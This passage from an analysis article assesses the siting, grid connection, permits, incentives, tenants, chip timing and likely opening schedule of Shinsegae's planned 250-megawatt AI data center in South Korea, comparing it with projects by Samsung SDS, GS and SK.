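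The data center would need between 96,000 and 192,000 square meters of land, or roughly 13 to 27 soccer fields, if it used as much land per megawatt as Samsung SDS's site in Gumi. Nam gives the area of that site as 46,000 square meters, for 60 megawatts that the company can later expand to 120. A taller building would need less land.

Distance from Seoul matters less for AI than for many other services. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Seoul and the far southwest takes about 4 milliseconds, or a little more if the cable route is indirect. A large language model often takes several tenths of a second to start its answer. Many of the public agencies the partners want as customers are also outside the capital, since most ministries have moved to Sejong, in the center of the country.

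Staffing is a bigger difficulty, because a provincial site has to attract engineers who can find work in Seoul. Samil PwC lists staffing and weaker network connections as the provinces' main drawbacks. It sees opportunities in Gangwon and the Chungcheong provinces, which border the capital region. South Chungcheong looks especially suitable for Shinsegae because it generates more than twice the electricity it uses and is close enough for staff to travel from Seoul.

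The government and the provinces also offer developers money and easier rules:

- **Connection charges.** New data centers in certain areas outside the capital region pay half the usual charge for electrical facilities. KEPCO designed this discount for users on ordinary distribution lines, so a 250-megawatt site on the transmission network may not qualify.
- **Grid reviews.** The government's AI plans include favorable treatment in the impact assessment for AI data centers outside the capital region.
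- **Direct purchases.** In special zones under the distributed energy law, a power producer can sell to nearby users without going through KEPCO. This mostly helps companies such as SK and GS that own power plants, but Shinsegae could sign a contract with a producer.
- **Regional prices.** The same law allows lower tariffs near power plants and higher ones in areas that depend on distant supply. A difference of 10 percent would be worth up to 39 billion won a year to a site of this size.

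Shinsegae should be able to find a willing local government. Of the private data center projects outside the capital region, 71 percent are still at the planning stage, compared with 11.5 percent inside it. Samil PwC also counts 28 projects backed by local governments, and the power capacity of most is not yet settled. A province with an empty industrial complex and no developer would have good reason to make Shinsegae an offer.

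The southwest has plenty of power, and Shinsegae is already working with officials in Gwangju on a Starfield mall. But Gwangju would be a sensitive site for the data center after the Starbucks Korea scandal.

### Building permits and a special law

Once the partners have a site, they need the local government's approval to build. Nam reports that Samsung SDS announced its investment in Gumi in January 2026, signed an MOU with the province and the city, and received the city's approval in late August. That process took about seven months, which is close to the best case because the site was known from the start and was in an established industrial district.

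Approval can take much longer near homes. Residents in the Seoul region have objected to data centers over noise and electromagnetic fields, and Samil PwC warns that such disputes can delay or stop a project. An industrial complex in a province avoids many of these disputes, which is another reason for Shinsegae to look there.

In 2025, members of the National Assembly introduced several bills for a special law on AI data centers. The bills were meant to combine separate permits into one procedure and make it easier to get power. Samil PwC's list of government measures includes tax support for investment, a wider choice of permitted locations, and lower requirements for elevators and public artworks. South Korean building rules base these requirements on floor area, which makes little sense for a large building with few people in it.

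Rules like these can save a developer months of paperwork, but they do much less to relieve the shortage of transmission lines. A law that speeds up every project's application could even lengthen the queue for the available power.

### Money, customers and chips

Much of the fundraising has to wait for a site, a grid connection and tenants. Samil PwC advises developers to sign customers before construction starts, through either advance leases or a master lease, in which one company rents the whole building and sublets it. In a "built-to-suit" project, the developer designs the center for one large tenant on a long lease.

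Large foreign cloud companies usually fill this role, and Samil PwC considers such tenants essential to the early growth of the Korean AI data center market. SK has AWS as a tenant. A similar tenant would be awkward for Shinsegae, which wants to become a cloud provider itself and promises customers independence from foreign platforms. A group of Korean banks or a large government contract would suit the plan better, but public agencies can't use the service until it has a security certificate.

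Some companies start building without tenants. GS had not named any when it broke ground, according to Voltgrid News. GS can take that risk more easily than E-mart, which has already made other purchases this year.

The chips should come late in the process, even though Shinsegae presented them in March as the part it had already secured. If the joint venture bought GPUs in 2027 for a building that opened in 2030, the chips would lose much of their value in storage. The venture would do better to reserve a place in Nvidia's production schedule and choose the model about a year before opening.

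### When could it open?

Samsung SDS's center in Gumi is a useful comparison because it was announced two months before Shinsegae's plan. Its construction had started by November 2, ten months after the announcement, and should take another 26 months. Shinsegae had no announced site almost nine months after signing, by which point Samsung SDS already had its building approval. On Samsung SDS's schedule, Shinsegae would break ground in mid-January 2027.

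GS moved even faster. It announced its project in June 2026, according to Telecompaper, five months before the groundbreaking, and the first 100 megawatts are due about a year and a half after that. But GS had presumably prepared much of the project before announcing it. Hyosung and ST Telemedia, by contrast, took five years after forming their partnership to open a data center of only 30 megawatts.

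Samsung SDS had a site from the beginning, so for Shinsegae the ten months should start when it chooses one. The table shows three possible schedules for the first stage.

| Scenario | Site chosen | Construction starts | First stage opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choice of site, then GS's construction pace | March 2027 | January 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Slower choice of site, then Gumi's construction pace | December 2027 | October 2028 | Late 2030 |
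| The same, with a year lost to the grid review | December 2027 | October 2029 | Late 2031 |

All three assume that the partners find the money and that neither withdraws. The first also requires that KEPCO have spare capacity at the site and that the grid review go smoothly. The second looks more likely because the group has never built a data center of this size. The third is also plausible, since more than half of the early applicants failed the review.

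The full 250 megawatts would take longer. SK originally scheduled 15 months to expand Ulsan from 40 to 100 megawatts. If Shinsegae opened its first 40 megawatts in late 2030 and expanded at that rate, it would reach 250 around spring 2035. GS plans to add capacity many times faster, so with enough money and customers Shinsegae could finish much sooner, but only if the grid connection is large enough from the start.
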